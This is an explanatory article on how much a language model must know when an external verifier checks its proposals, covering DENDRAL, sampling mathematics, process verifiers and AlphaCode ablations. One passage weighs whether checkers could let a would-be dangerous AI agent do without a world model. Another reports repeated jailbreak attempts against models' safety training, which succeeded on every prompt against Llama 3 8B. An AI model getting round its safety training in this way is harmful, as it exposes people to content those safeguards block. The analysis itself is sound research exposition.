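# How much a language model must know when an external checker tests its proposals

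## What is a generate-and-test system, and what is in dispute?

A generate-and-test system produces a candidate answer, checks it, and repeats until a candidate passes or time runs out. The method is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. Today the generator is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue the text it is given. The checker is ordinary software, such as a test suite for computer programs, a proof checker for mathematics, or a simulator for plans. Researchers have used these systems to write competition programs, look for new mathematical objects, and draw up plans. They disagree about how much the language model needs to know. A model that knows little may be enough if the checker catches every mistake, or it may never produce an answer worth accepting.

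### The loop in one small puzzle

In the 24 puzzle, a player must make 24 from four given numbers, using each number exactly once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and parentheses. Given 4, 7, 8 and 8, a language model might first propose 4 × 7 − 8/8. A calculator evaluates this to 27 and rejects it. The model then proposes (7 − 8/8) × 4, the calculator gets 24, and the loop stops.

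The language model here is the proposer, the part of the system that produces candidates. The calculator is the verifier, an external program that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate. "External" means the verdict does not depend on the model's evaluation of its answer.

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong candidate. A calculator alone is not sound for this puzzle, because it would accept 8 + 8 + 8, which equals 24 but uses one 8 too many and leaves out the 4 and the 7. The verifier must also compare the numbers in the expression with those in the puzzle. A sound verifier can still reject correct answers. For example, 8/(3 − 8/3) is a correct answer for the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, but a program that works in rounded decimals gets slightly less than 24 and rejects it if it requires exactly 24. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) note in *Position* that a verifier for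 this puzzle is trivial to write. For most planning problems, someone has to do substantial work to write one.

A system's search space is the set of candidates it can express, which people define when they set up the problem. In this example, the four numbers have 12 distinct orders, and there are 64 ways to choose the three operations and 5 ways to place the parentheses, which makes 3,840 expressions. Of these, 22 equal 24, including 7 × 8 − 4 × 8 and (4 + 7 − 8) × 8.

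A language model draws each piece of text at random from a weighted list of options, so the same prompt can yield a different expression each time. Its proposal distribution is the set of probabilities with which it produces each possible candidate for a given prompt. The per-sample success rate, p, is the probability that one candidate is correct. A proposer that picked evenly at random among the 3,840 expressions would have a p of 22/3,840, or about one in 175. A proposer that more often produces expressions of the form "4 times something that makes 6" should have a much higher p, because its distribution has a higher concentration, meaning that more of it lies on correct or useful candidates. The sampling budget, k, is the number of candidates the system draws for one problem. Coverage, also written pass@k, is the share of puzzles in a collection for which at least one of the k candidates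 is correct.

This puzzle doesn't require a language model, because a computer can test all 3,840 expressions in a moment. Testing every possibility isn't feasible for programs and proofs, because the number of possible texts multiplies with each added symbol. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 texts of length 100.

Some verifiers return a score or a report of faults, not just a yes or a no. The rejected guess, 4 × 7 − 8/8, was three too high, and adding parentheses gives the correct answer, 4 × (7 − 8/8) = 24. Evolutionary search uses near misses like this one. In each round, the system gives the best-scoring candidates so far back to the proposer, which varies them. In a plan-critic loop, the model proposes a plan, critics report its faults, and the model tries again.

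When a system with this many parts succeeds, it is hard to tell how much each part contributed. The standard way to find out is an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part and measures how the results change. For example, one could replace the language model with the blind picker, keep the same calculator and budget, and count how many puzzles the system solves. If the count hardly drops, the model was contributing little.

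World knowledge is easily confused with a world model. World knowledge is any information about a domain, in whatever form, that makes good candidates more probable. The habit of looking for a 6 to go with the 4 is world knowledge, and so is the memory of a solved puzzle with similar numbers. A world model is more demanding, because it must be an internal representation that can predict what would follow from actions or changes in a domain, including unfamiliar ones. A proposer with a world model of arithmetic could work out the value of a new expression before any calculator did, or predict that changing the 7 to a 9 in (7 − 8/8) × 4 moves the total from 24 to 32. A proposer may have plenty of world knowledge and no world model, and an observer might not be able to tell from a handful of its guesses.

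### Where the idea comes from

Generate-and-test and its main weakness both appear in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which John McCarthy and three colleagues wrote in 1955 to plan AI's founding workshop. The proposal considers problems for which a machine can test whether a proposed answer is valid. One way to solve such a problem is to try all possible answers in order. McCarthy and his colleagues call this method inefficient and look for grounds to exclude it.

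Ten years later a group at Stanford University ran into the inefficiency in practice. Their program, DENDRAL, had to work out the structure of an unknown organic compound from its mass spectrum. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules apart with an electron beam and records the masses of the pieces. DENDRAL's generator used an algorithm by the geneticist Joshua Lederberg that lists every way of joining a given set of atoms exactly once. Its tester predicted the spectrum of each candidate structure and compared it with the measured one. In *On Generality and Problem Solving*, Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg describe the design as generate-and-test, a term they take from the computer scientist Allen Newell. They write that the plain version broke down because "the generator is too prolific and the test is too expensive". The generator contained no theory of mass spectrometry, so it produced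 every chemically plausible structure whether or not the spectrum supported it, and the tester needed a lot of computing time for each.

The remedy was to move chemical knowledge from the test into the generator. In *HEURISTIC DENDRAL*, Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum work through the example of 3-octanone, which has eight carbon atoms, sixteen hydrogens and one oxygen. The rules of valence alone permit 790 structures for that formula, and stability constraints reduce the number to 698. Before generating any structures, the program compared the compound's spectrum with rules the group had learned from chemists. One rule treats strong peaks at masses 57 and 72, together with strong peaks at 29 and 57 units below the mass of the whole molecule, as the sign of an ethyl ketone group. The spectrum had all four peaks, so the program required that group in every candidate. It also excluded ten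 other groups because the spectrum failed the rules for them. The generator then produced three structures, the first of which was 3-octanone.

Knowledge could replace nearly all of the search. For one amine, Feigenbaum and colleagues count more than 14 million possible structures. Rules applied to the mass spectrum left about 1.3 million, and adding the number of methyl groups, obtained from a second instrument, left only one. They estimate that on such problems the specialised methods ran up to 30,000 times faster than the most general ones.

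Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) explain in *DENDRAL* that some of the testing had to stay at the end, because the theory of fragmentation can generally rule out only finished structures. They also recount that the chemist Carl Djerassi watched an early version of the program and saw how stupid it was, so the group asked what he knew about the problem that the program did not. Years of asking that question led them to what they call the knowledge principle, that a system performs well mainly because of the specific knowledge it can use, and that even a simple method of inference is then enough. They grant that the success of one project could not settle the matter.

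People wrote DENDRAL's knowledge as explicit rules, so anyone could look up which part of the program held it. A language model learns whatever knowledge it has from text, and there is no list of rules to show what it learned. This is a large part of why the old question has returned and is now harder to answer.

### Three answers

One answer is that a verifier lets a model solve problems without understanding them, because the model only has to guess. Kambhampati (2024) argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that language models do not reason in any principled way, but carry out a kind of approximate retrieval, piecing together likely continuations from patterns in their training text. He still considers them good sources of ideas, provided that something else verifies those ideas. In the LLM-Modulo framework, which he and his colleagues proposed, sound external critics do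 the verifying and provide any guarantee of correctness.

Kambhampati and colleagues state that the completeness of a generate-and-test system, its ability to find a solution where one exists, depends on whether the model can generate the relevant candidates. They call language models approximate knowledge sources. In their account, the model makes informed guesses but cannot assemble its knowledge into a plan that works or tell whether it has done so.

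A second answer builds on that dependence, holding that a verifier helps only if good candidates are already fairly probable. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) observe that, with unlimited samples, any model that gives every sequence a nonzero probability would solve every problem. But repeated sampling is practical only if a success appears within a feasible number of samples. The verifier can pick one good candidate out of many bad ones, but something has to generate that candidate first. DENDRAL's prolific generator illustrates the same point in chemistry.

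The two positions are closer than they first seem, since both hold that p must be above zero and that a sound verifier is useful. They disagree about how high p can get in a model that has no understanding of the domain, and about how low it can be before sampling becomes impractical. Experiments can address both questions because they are about quantities. A verifier that returns scores or explanations may also raise p for the next guess, in which case it does more than select among guesses.

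On the third answer, much of the knowledge lies in how people set up the problem, rather than in the model or the verifier. The usual example is FunSearch, a system that combines a language model with an automatic evaluator to search for short computer programs. Google DeepMind (2023), which built it, describes a back-and-forth between those two components in which early solutions "evolve" into new knowledge. Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, points out that the model is given two versions of one subroutine and has to produce a similar third. Its prompt leaves out both the mathematical problem and the larger program that contains the subroutine. People write the larger program, the scoring procedure, and the first versions of the subroutine. Marcus, in *Sorry, but FunSearch probably isn’t a milestone in scientific discovery*, likewise argues that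 mathematicians had to write problem-specific code for every problem. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, asks how many hours of human work and how many attempts with different settings went into the published results of AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch.

The complaint has precedents. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown discuss AM, a 1970s program that seemed to discover mathematical concepts by itself. They attribute its power to its many heuristics, or rules of thumb, and say it was ultimately limited, apparently, by its inability to find new ones for the fields it opened up. People can also supply knowledge while a system runs. Kambhampati compares some reports of reasoning in language models to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture. A person who knows the right answer and keeps telling the model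 to try again may be steering it to that answer.

Even in the 24 puzzle, some of the knowledge is in the design, because limiting the candidates to four numbers and four operations cuts an endless set of texts down to 3,840. Still, either side could cite Davis's description of FunSearch. A model that contributes something useful without being told the problem seems to show that a verifier can make up for missing understanding. But the model may equally be doing a job that any source of small variations could have done, within a design that supplies the real knowledge. Telling these two explanations apart requires an ablation.

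Some people argue that language models lack the world models that a dangerous agent would need, and others reply that external checkers could fill the gap. Kambhampati once joked in a footnote that if GPT-4 ever went rogue, one could stop it by giving it a simple planning problem. That would work only if the model had no access to a simulator or plan checker. If checking can replace understanding, the lack of a world model offers protection only in domains where an agent can't get a usable checker. If the model must already be fairly likely to propose good candidates, we should measure how much it knows about the domain in which it might do harm. And if most of the work is in setting up the generate-and-test system, the risk depends heavily on whether an agent could do that without people.

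## How much can a checker add to what the model already knows?

From the per-sample success rate p and the sampling budget k, one can work out how much knowledge a large budget can replace.

### The chance of success within k tries

Assume for now that the verifier never makes a mistake and that the proposer draws each candidate independently, with the same probability p of being correct. One candidate is wrong with probability 1 − p, and all k candidates are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

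The chance that at least one of k guesses is correct is never more than kp, where p is the chance that a single guess is correct. Each guess adds at most p, and a run with two correct guesses still counts as one success. In the 24 puzzle, the blind picker's p is about 1 in 175, so ten guesses give it a 5.6% chance of success, just below the limit of 5.7%. After 175 guesses, kp reaches 1, but the true chance is 63%, because some runs contain several correct guesses and others contain none.

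For a 95% chance of success, (1 − p)^k, the chance that all k guesses fail, must fall to 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so k must be about 3/p. The blind picker therefore needs about 520 guesses, and a proposer with a p of one in a million needs about three million.

The bound also gives a minimum for p. If a system solves a problem half the time with 1,000 samples, its p on that problem must be at least 1 in 2,000.

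### Counting selection in bits

We can measure how much a checker adds in bits, where each bit doubles the probability of success. Drawing k candidates and filtering them multiplies that probability by at most k, so it adds at most log2 k bits. Raising this limit by one bit takes twice as many samples. A thousand samples add at most 10 bits, a million at most 20, and a billion at most 30.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar limit for best-of-n sampling, which draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The paper measures how far selection moves the distribution of answers away from the model's own by averaging, over the selected answers, the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. This average is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n in natural units, which is 18.5 bits for a million samples.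 Earlier papers had treated this formula as the exact value, but the paper shows that it can be far too high. In its example, a model gives a good and a bad answer with equal probability. Selection can at most double the chance of the good one, so no number of samples adds more than one bit.

A language model writes a program one token, or piece of text, at a time. With a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, or about 2^13, there are about 2^2,600 possible strings of 200 tokens. If only one of them is correct and the proposer picks uniformly at random, the chance p that a sample is correct is about 2^−2,600. A million samples, the scale of the largest budgets for the programming system AlphaCode, raise the chance of success to about 2^−2,580.

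Real problems have many correct programs, since a programmer can rename variables, reorder lines or choose another method. Each doubling of the number of correct programs doubles the blind picker's p and narrows the gap by one bit. Grace Solomonoff gives an example in *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*. If coin flips determine every bit of a program, a particular 100-bit program has probability 2^−100. But 2^50 programs of 110 bits each have a combined probability of 2^−60, so the coin flips are far more likely to produce one of these longer programs than the 100-bit one.

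Even so, a million blind samples would have a realistic chance of including a correct program only if about one string in a million were correct. For that to be true, all but one or two of the 200 tokens would have to be free to take any value. No useful program allows that much variation, so the proposer must supply nearly all of the missing bits.

We can express this requirement per token. Suppose that at each of the 200 positions the model has the same chance of writing a token that keeps the program on course to be correct.

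| Chance of an acceptable token | p for the whole program | Samples for 95% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 in 10 billion | 4 billion |
| 95% | 1 in 29,000 | 85,000 |
| 99% | 13% | 21 |

Raising the model's chance of getting each token right from 90% to 95% helps as much as sampling 50,000 times as many proposals. Some of the knowledge behind that accuracy is basic, such as knowing to close every bracket and to define a variable before using it. But it is still world knowledge, and a system without it can't make up the difference by sampling.

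In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this for best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling succeeds if and only if good answers are at most about n times rarer in the model's output than in a distribution that performs the task well. They call this property coverage, although it is closer to concentration than to pass@k. They also show that training a model to predict the next token tends to produce coverage, and that long answers don't necessarily prevent it. But their theory assumes that good answers are already reasonably common in the training data, so it doesn't guarantee coverage for problems whose solutions resemble nothing in those data, which is where people most disagree about what language models can do.

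A cleverer algorithm than plain resampling does not remove the requirement. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) study algorithms that learn from a verifier's rewards and can use the language model only by sampling from it. For a simplified family of models, they prove a worst-case minimum on the number of samples, and therefore on computing time. This minimum grows in proportion to how much rarer the best answers are in the original model than in the ideal trained one. It applies even when a few of the verifier's verdicts would contain enough information to learn the task.

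### When the verifier can score partial progress

The limit of log2 k bits applies to one round of drawing and filtering. A verifier that can score unfinished work lets the system keep its progress and filter again. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the proposer gets each one right with probability 1 in 1,000. If the verifier checks each step, the system needs about 1,000 tries per step, or 10,000 in all. If the verifier checks only finished solutions, all ten steps must be right in the same attempt, which takes about 10^30 attempts on average. The ten rounds of step-by-step selection supply about 10 bits each, or 100 bits in total, while a single round of 10,000 samples could supply at most about 13.

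Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, prove the same effect for a proposer that writes zeros and ones at random and must produce a string of D zeros. On average, it must generate D × 2^D symbols if the string is checked only at the end, but only 2D with a perfect process verifier, a program that accepts an unfinished string only if some continuation would make it correct. For 100 zeros, that is about 10^32 symbols compared with 200.

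With a perfect process verifier, the proposer would need to know almost nothing. The system could try tokens at each position until one passed, which would take at most 1.6 million checks for the 200-token program. But the verifier would have to recognise whether any fragment is the beginning of a correct program. Botta and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the knapsack problem, which involves picking numbers from a list that add up to an exact total. Checking a finished selection takes one sum, but a verifier that could always tell whether a partial selection can still reach the total would solve the whole problem. That problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently.

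*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal score of an unfinished answer as the average final reward over all the ways the model might complete it. Computing this exactly is usually intractable, so people train a second model to estimate it, and the estimates have errors. In one of the paper's examples, every score arrives one step too late to help choose the current step, so a system that selects step by step does no better than the unaided model. In another, the score is slightly too high whenever the latest letter is an "a". The answers stay valid, but over a long text the small bias accumulates until the mix of answers is badly skewed.

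Rohatgi and colleagues propose an algorithm that sometimes deletes its latest step and tries again. This helps because a later score can show that the previous step was bad. They prove that, for a broad class of scoring errors, this backtracking keeps the errors from growing with the length of the answer.

The score also has to improve at every step. If two of the ten steps raise the score only when both are in place, the system must find them together, and that pair alone takes about a million tries. A good score for a dead end is worse, because the system will keep building on it.

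The proposer needs a workable chance of success at every step. If nine of the steps have a chance of 1 in 1,000 and the tenth has a chance of 1 in a billion, the search takes about a billion tries, nearly all of them on the tenth. Staged selection lets a proposer succeed even if it is never likely to write the whole solution at once, and evolutionary search depends on the same effect. Rohatgi and colleagues give mathematical examples in which the model needs its probabilities raised by a factor of only 2 at each step, although the factor for a whole answer of H steps is 2^H.

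### Levin's universal search

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a search that needs no knowledge of the problem beyond a way to check answers. *Algorithmic Information Theory* illustrates the idea with two algorithms, when nobody knows which will be faster on a given problem. Running both side by side at half speed, and stopping when either finishes, takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone.

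Levin's search runs all possible programs, giving each program of length l bits a 2^−l share of the computing time, and checks whatever they output. According to *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, the search takes at most 2^l times as long as any program of length l that solves the problem. The check has to be fast, because the search applies it to the output of every program that finishes.

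Since 2^−l is also the probability of writing that program by flipping coins, the search time is roughly the program's running time, T, divided by its prior probability, P. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, called T/P the "conceptual jump size". Grace Solomonoff quotes him as saying he had used T/P as a rough estimate of search time before he met Levin, but had no proof that any search could achieve it.

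This search is the purest case of a checker replacing understanding. It will eventually solve any problem that some program can solve, provided a checker can recognise the answer. But if the shortest suitable program is 100 bits long, the search may take 10^30 times as long as the program itself.

Learning reduces the search needed by raising P. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) replaces the coin flips with a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible next action. The search examines at most d/π positions before it finds a solution, where d is the number of positions on the path to that solution and π is the probability the policy gives the path. If the path has 50 positions and a probability of one in a million, the search examines at most 50 million positions. When there are many improbable solutions, drawing whole paths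 at random can be better, because the number of draws needed then depends on the sum of the solutions' probabilities. In tests on 1,000 levels of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the methods used a neural network as the policy and were competitive with a leading general-purpose planner.

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) extends the argument to language models. In their account, a general solver is slower than the best specialised solver by a factor that grows in inverse proportion to the probability the general solver assigns to the specialised one. Achille and Soatto prove that the maximum speedup from training, measured in bits, equals the information that the training data share with the solution. If the data shorten the description of the solution by 30 bits, the search can become about a billion times faster. Brute force needs no such information when time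 is unlimited, so they conclude that success rates mean little unless one also counts the time spent.

They also point out that drawing complete attempts until one succeeds can waste time, because an unlucky attempt may run for a very long time. It is better to divide the time among several open attempts, or to cut attempts off and restart them on a schedule. Such a schedule changes how efficiently a system uses its p, but it can't help a system whose p is negligible.

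### Why coverage keeps rising over many problems

On a single problem, the chance that all k samples fail shrinks exponentially with k. Across a collection of problems, however, coverage often rises by a similar amount each time k grows tenfold, as Brown and colleagues found in several of their experiments. Both patterns can hold because p, the chance that one sample succeeds, varies enormously from problem to problem.

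Suppose a collection has six equal groups of problems, with p equal to 1 in 10 in the easiest group, 1 in 100 in the next, and so on down to 1 in a million. Coverage is 13% with 10 samples, 29% with 100, 46% with 1,000, 62% with 10,000 and 79% with 100,000. Each tenfold increase in samples solves about one more group's worth of problems, so coverage plotted against k on a logarithmic scale is nearly a straight line. The line flattens once the hardest group is mostly solved, because there are no harder groups left to add.

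Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analyse a closely related pattern. In some experiments, the negative logarithm of coverage falls as a power law, a·k^(−b), where a and b depend on the model and the problems. Coverage plotted against the logarithm of k then follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight in the middle. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this power law appears for large k exactly when the collection contains enough very hard problems, in the sense that the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1).

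They checked this on 128 mathematics problems that Pythia models, a family of open language models, had attempted many times, and on records of repeated attempts to get around several models' safety training with 159 harmful prompts. The failure rate on each problem or prompt fell exponentially, as the formula predicts, and the power law appeared only in the average. Llama 3 8B did not follow the power law. Its curve rose faster than the other models' curves because every prompt had succeeded against it within the sampling budget, which left no group of very hard prompts to slow the average.

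A steadily rising curve therefore doesn't show that sampling overcomes a lack of knowledge. The problems a system newly solves at k = 10,000 are mostly those where p was already around 1 in 10,000. The curve also doesn't show what more samples would achieve. If 10,000 samples on a problem all fail, p could be 1 in 20,000 or 2^−2,600. Schaeffer and colleagues get better forecasts by estimating how p is distributed across problems than by extending the curve. On simulated data, this reduced the relative error in the exponent b roughly tenfold.

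### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

Test suites often miss errors, so some wrong candidates pass. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct candidate but also 1% of the wrong ones. If 0.1% of the model's candidates are correct, then out of 100,000 candidates, 100 correct ones and 999 wrong ones pass, so only 9% of the accepted candidates are correct. If 10% are correct, then 10,000 correct candidates and 900 wrong ones pass, and the figure is 92%. Drawing more samples on a given problem makes it more likely that something passes, but it doesn't make an accepted candidate more likely to be correct.

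A pass from this verifier multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by 100. That is a gain of 6.6 bits, and drawing a million samples doesn't increase it. To make full use of 20 bits of selection, a verifier would have to pass fewer than one in a million wrong candidates. Rejecting correct candidates is a much smaller problem. A verifier that rejects half of them only doubles the number of samples needed, as long as it doesn't reject every correct answer to some problem.

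Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on two sets of short programming tasks. They used the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to check which accepted programs were correct. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also converted every number to an integer. It passed because the original tests contained only integers. The weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that these models understand the tasks less well, but a lower p would also produce this pattern, even if all wrong programs were equally likely to pass.

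The share of wrong programs among those accepted also grew with the sampling budget. The model solves easy tasks within a few tries, so later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, where p is low. Stroebl and colleagues penalized each accepted wrong program four times as much as they rewarded a correct one. With that penalty, the best budget was five samples or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they tested, even though they ignored the cost of computing. These models date from 2024 or earlier. With a newer model that has a higher p, a smaller share of the programs that pass the same tests would be wrong.

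False acceptances also undermine staged selection. In the ten-step example, suppose the check at each step accepts 1% of wrong steps, and only a sound check at the end catches the ones that get through. Each accepted step is then correct 9% of the time, and all ten are correct about 4 times in 100 billion. If the system has to start over after every failure, it needs about 2 × 10^13 tries, which is two billion times as many as with perfect step checks but far fewer than the 10^30 attempts needed with no step checks.

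## What did AlphaCode's million samples per problem buy?

AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, was the first AI system to perform about as well as the median human competitor. It generated up to a million programs for a single problem. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) varied the model, the number of samples and the method of choosing among them, so it shows what each contributed at a time when models had a low p on most contest problems.

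### From a problem to ten submissions

A contest problem describes a task, often as a story, and gives one or two example inputs with the correct outputs. Competitors submit programs to a judge, which runs them on a larger set of hidden tests with limits on time and memory. In one problem of medium difficulty, the program must decide whether someone could produce one string by typing another and pressing Backspace in place of some of its letters. The example has four pairs of strings, with the answers yes, no, no and yes. A program that answered at random would get all four right one time in 16, so the example tests are not a sound verifier.

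Li and colleagues built the proposer by pre-training a language model on 715 gigabytes of public code from GitHub, then fine-tuning it (training it further) on 13,328 earlier contest problems with human solutions. They labelled each solution in the training text as correct or incorrect so that they could later ask the model for a correct one. The fine-tuning also gave more weight to tokens to which the model already assigned high probability. This favoured getting some approach right over covering every approach people had used, and made the proposal distribution more concentrated.

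For each new problem, the system wrote half of its programs in Python and half in C++, with random topic labels and difficulty ratings in the prompt to make the programs more varied. It then ran every program on the example tests, and more than 99% failed. On about a tenth of the problems, no program passed.

Thousands of programs could still remain, and the team allowed only ten submissions per problem. A second model therefore wrote extra test inputs, without correct outputs. The system ran the remaining programs on these inputs and grouped those that gave the same results. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group. Li and colleagues suggest that this works because correct programs tend to behave alike, while wrong ones can fail in many ways.

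In ten simulated contests on the website Codeforces, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3% of participants. It needed 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved.

### A thousand times more samples

Li and colleagues mostly report 10@k, the share of problems that a system solves with ten submissions chosen from k samples. This can't exceed pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of the k samples is correct, and it is lower if the system sometimes leaves every correct program out of its ten submissions.

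With clustering, AlphaCode's largest model, which had 41 billion parameters, solved 21.0% of 117 validation problems with 1,000 samples per problem and 34.2% with a million. The extra 999,000 samples per problem solved about 15 more problems, an average of more than seven million additional programs for each. The last tenfold increase in samples added 2.4 percentage points, less than half as much as either of the two before it. On a separate set of 165 test problems, the solve rate rose from 16.4% with 1,000 samples to 29.6% with 100,000.

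These rates are too high, because the tests accepted many programs that were too slow. Li and colleagues checked one accepted solution for each of 50 problems that a smaller model had solved. They found that 4% of the solutions were wrong and that 46% were either wrong or too slow. The Codeforces rankings don't have this flaw, because the team submitted those programs to the site's own judge.

Even if we take the rates at face value, AlphaCode needed only 1,000 samples per problem to solve about three-fifths as many problems as it did with a million. By the kp bound, a million samples can raise the chance of success at most a millionfold over a single guess, and the single guess's chance of success had to come from training.

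Li and colleagues also measured p directly on five problems, using a one-billion-parameter model and 100,000 samples per problem, and found values from 0.17% to 12%. They then rewrote the problem statements to make the required algorithm more explicit. In one of the originals, a girl called Mocha may repeatedly choose a stretch of a sequence and combine its numbers in mirrored pairs, and she wants to make the largest number as small as possible. The rewritten version asks for the bitwise AND of all the numbers, a standard operation on binary digits. The model's p on this problem rose from 12% to 56%.

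On another of the five problems, p rose from just under 1% to 85%. With the original wording, the system would have needed about 200 samples for an 85% chance of success. The model could evidently write that program once it knew what to compute, and sampling was making up for its difficulty in working that out. p rose less on the other three problems, reaching only 1.25% on the hardest.

### Weakening the proposer

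To measure how much pre-training contributed, Li and colleagues trained several versions of the one-billion-parameter model with different pre-training and the same kind of fine-tuning on contest problems. The table gives the share of validation problems each version solved with ten submissions.

| Pre-training data | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 7.0% | 10.5% |
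| GitHub, Python only | 5.8% | 11.1% | 15.5% |
| General text with some code | 9.7% | 16.1% | 21.2% |
| GitHub, all languages | 12.4% | 17.3% | 21.5% |

The model with full GitHub pre-training solved more problems with 1,000 samples than the model without pre-training solved with 100,000, so pre-training helped more than taking 100 times as many samples. Even the weakest model had been trained on human solutions to thousands of contest problems.

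The contest data were just as necessary. A model of the same size trained only on GitHub solved none of the validation problems with 13,000 samples each. Pretraining on general text worked nearly as well as pretraining on the full GitHub collection when the most samples were drawn, which fits the evidence that understanding the problem statement was a large part of the difficulty. But the general text included some GitHub code, so the comparison can't separate reading skill from programming skill.

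Smaller changes to the training helped most when samples were scarce. Labelling solutions as correct or incorrect and giving more weight to probable tokens together raised the solve rate from 6.8% to 12.4% at 1,000 samples, but only from 22.4% to 24.2% at a million. Clustering, by contrast, made no clear difference at 1,000 samples but added about four points at a million. More samples could thus partly make up for fine-tuning that focused them less well on correct solutions, but the system then needed a better way to choose among its candidates.

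Larger models also gained more from each tenfold increase in samples. Without clustering, the models with 9 billion and 41 billion parameters both solved 16.9% of the validation problems at 1,000 samples. At a million samples, the smaller model solved 30.1% and the larger one 31.8%. The gap is small, but Li and colleagues found that across all five model sizes, solve rates tended to rise faster with more samples when the model was better.

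### Why the example tests were necessary

When Li and colleagues skipped the filtering and submitted ten randomly chosen programs, drawing more samples did not change the solve rate, because choosing ten at random from a million is no better than drawing only ten.

Suppose one program in 1,000 is correct, and one in 100 passes the example tests, including all the correct ones. Ten programs chosen at random would include a correct one about 1% of the time, compared with 65% for ten chosen from those that pass. Generating more samples helps because enough programs then pass to fill the ten submissions.

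*A short comment on AlphaCode* (Davis, 2022) estimates that AlphaCode's success rate would fall by a factor of about 100 without the example tests. A filter that keeps 1% of programs can raise the chance that a single submission is correct by at most a factor of 100. The overall loss should be smaller on easy problems, where unfiltered submissions sometimes succeed.

The results that Li and colleagues reproduce for Codex, an earlier OpenAI model, show this difference on APPS, another collection of programming problems. Five unfiltered submissions solved 9.65% of the introductory problems and 0.09% of the competition problems. Five submissions chosen from 1,000 filtered samples solved 24.52% and 3.08%, so filtering multiplied the solve rate by about 2.5 on introductory problems and 34 on competition problems. An AlphaCode model gained much less on the same competition problems, rising from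 7.06% to 7.75% even with 50,000 samples to filter. That small gain is hard to interpret because the APPS tests accept many wrong programs.

### AlphaCode 2 needed about 100 samples

AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 problems from 12 recent Codeforces contests, compared with 25% for AlphaCode, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023). Both systems could draw a million samples per problem, but AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 to match AlphaCode's results with a million. The improvements replaced about 13 of the 20 bits that a million samples can supply.

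The new system differed in several ways. It used a stronger base model, Gemini Pro, which the developers fine-tuned on more contest problems and then on a second, higher-quality dataset. They divided the sampling among several fine-tuned versions. Another Gemini Pro model, trained to estimate whether a program was correct, chose the best candidate from each cluster. Google DeepMind did not publish an ablation that separates the effects of these changes.

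The scoring model probably explains little of the result at 100 samples. About 5% of AlphaCode 2's programs passed the example tests, so 100 samples left about five candidates on average. The system could submit ten, so there was little need to rank them. Most of the improvement must have come from the proposer. Either the base model or the training data could be responsible, but both work by making good programs more probable.

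AlphaCode 2 still needed the verifier. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the system relied heavily on filtering out bad programs and needed too much trial and error to be affordable at scale.

### Would a 200-line program take 10^60 samples?

Davis compares AlphaCode to monkeys typing Hamlet, although he grants that DeepMind trained it remarkably well. He expects the number of samples needed to grow exponentially with the length of the program. AlphaCode needed a million samples to solve 34% of problems whose solutions had about 20 lines. Davis says a 200-line program, a standard assignment in a second-year computer science course, might well require 10^60 samples, though nobody can be sure without an experiment.

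One can reconstruct his figure by treating the long program as ten blocks of 20 lines. If the model gets each block right once in a million attempts, independently of the others, it needs an average of (10^6)^10, or 10^60, attempts to get all ten right. If it gets each block right half the time, it needs 2^10, or about 1,000.

| Chance of a correct 20-line block | Equivalent chance per line | Average samples for 200 lines |
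|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 50% | 10^60 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 71% | 10^30 |
| 1 in 2 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 9 in 10 | 99.5% | 3 |

As Davis says, the number of samples needed grows exponentially in every row. At 97% accuracy per line, a 400-line program takes about a million samples, and an 800-line program about a trillion. But the size of the exponent depends on the model, and raising accuracy from 50% to 97% per line removes 57 zeros from the estimate for 200 lines.

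Davis's starting figure was also pessimistic for AlphaCode, which solved 21% of the validation problems with 1,000 samples. But the blocks of a real program are not independent, and a mistake in one can spoil the others, although many blocks are more routine than the core of a contest problem. If each block had reliable tests, selecting a working version of one block at a time would take only about ten million samples, even if one sample in a million worked for each block.

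So Davis's argument is strong against a system that keeps the same proposer and tests only finished programs. After 2022, developers changed both.

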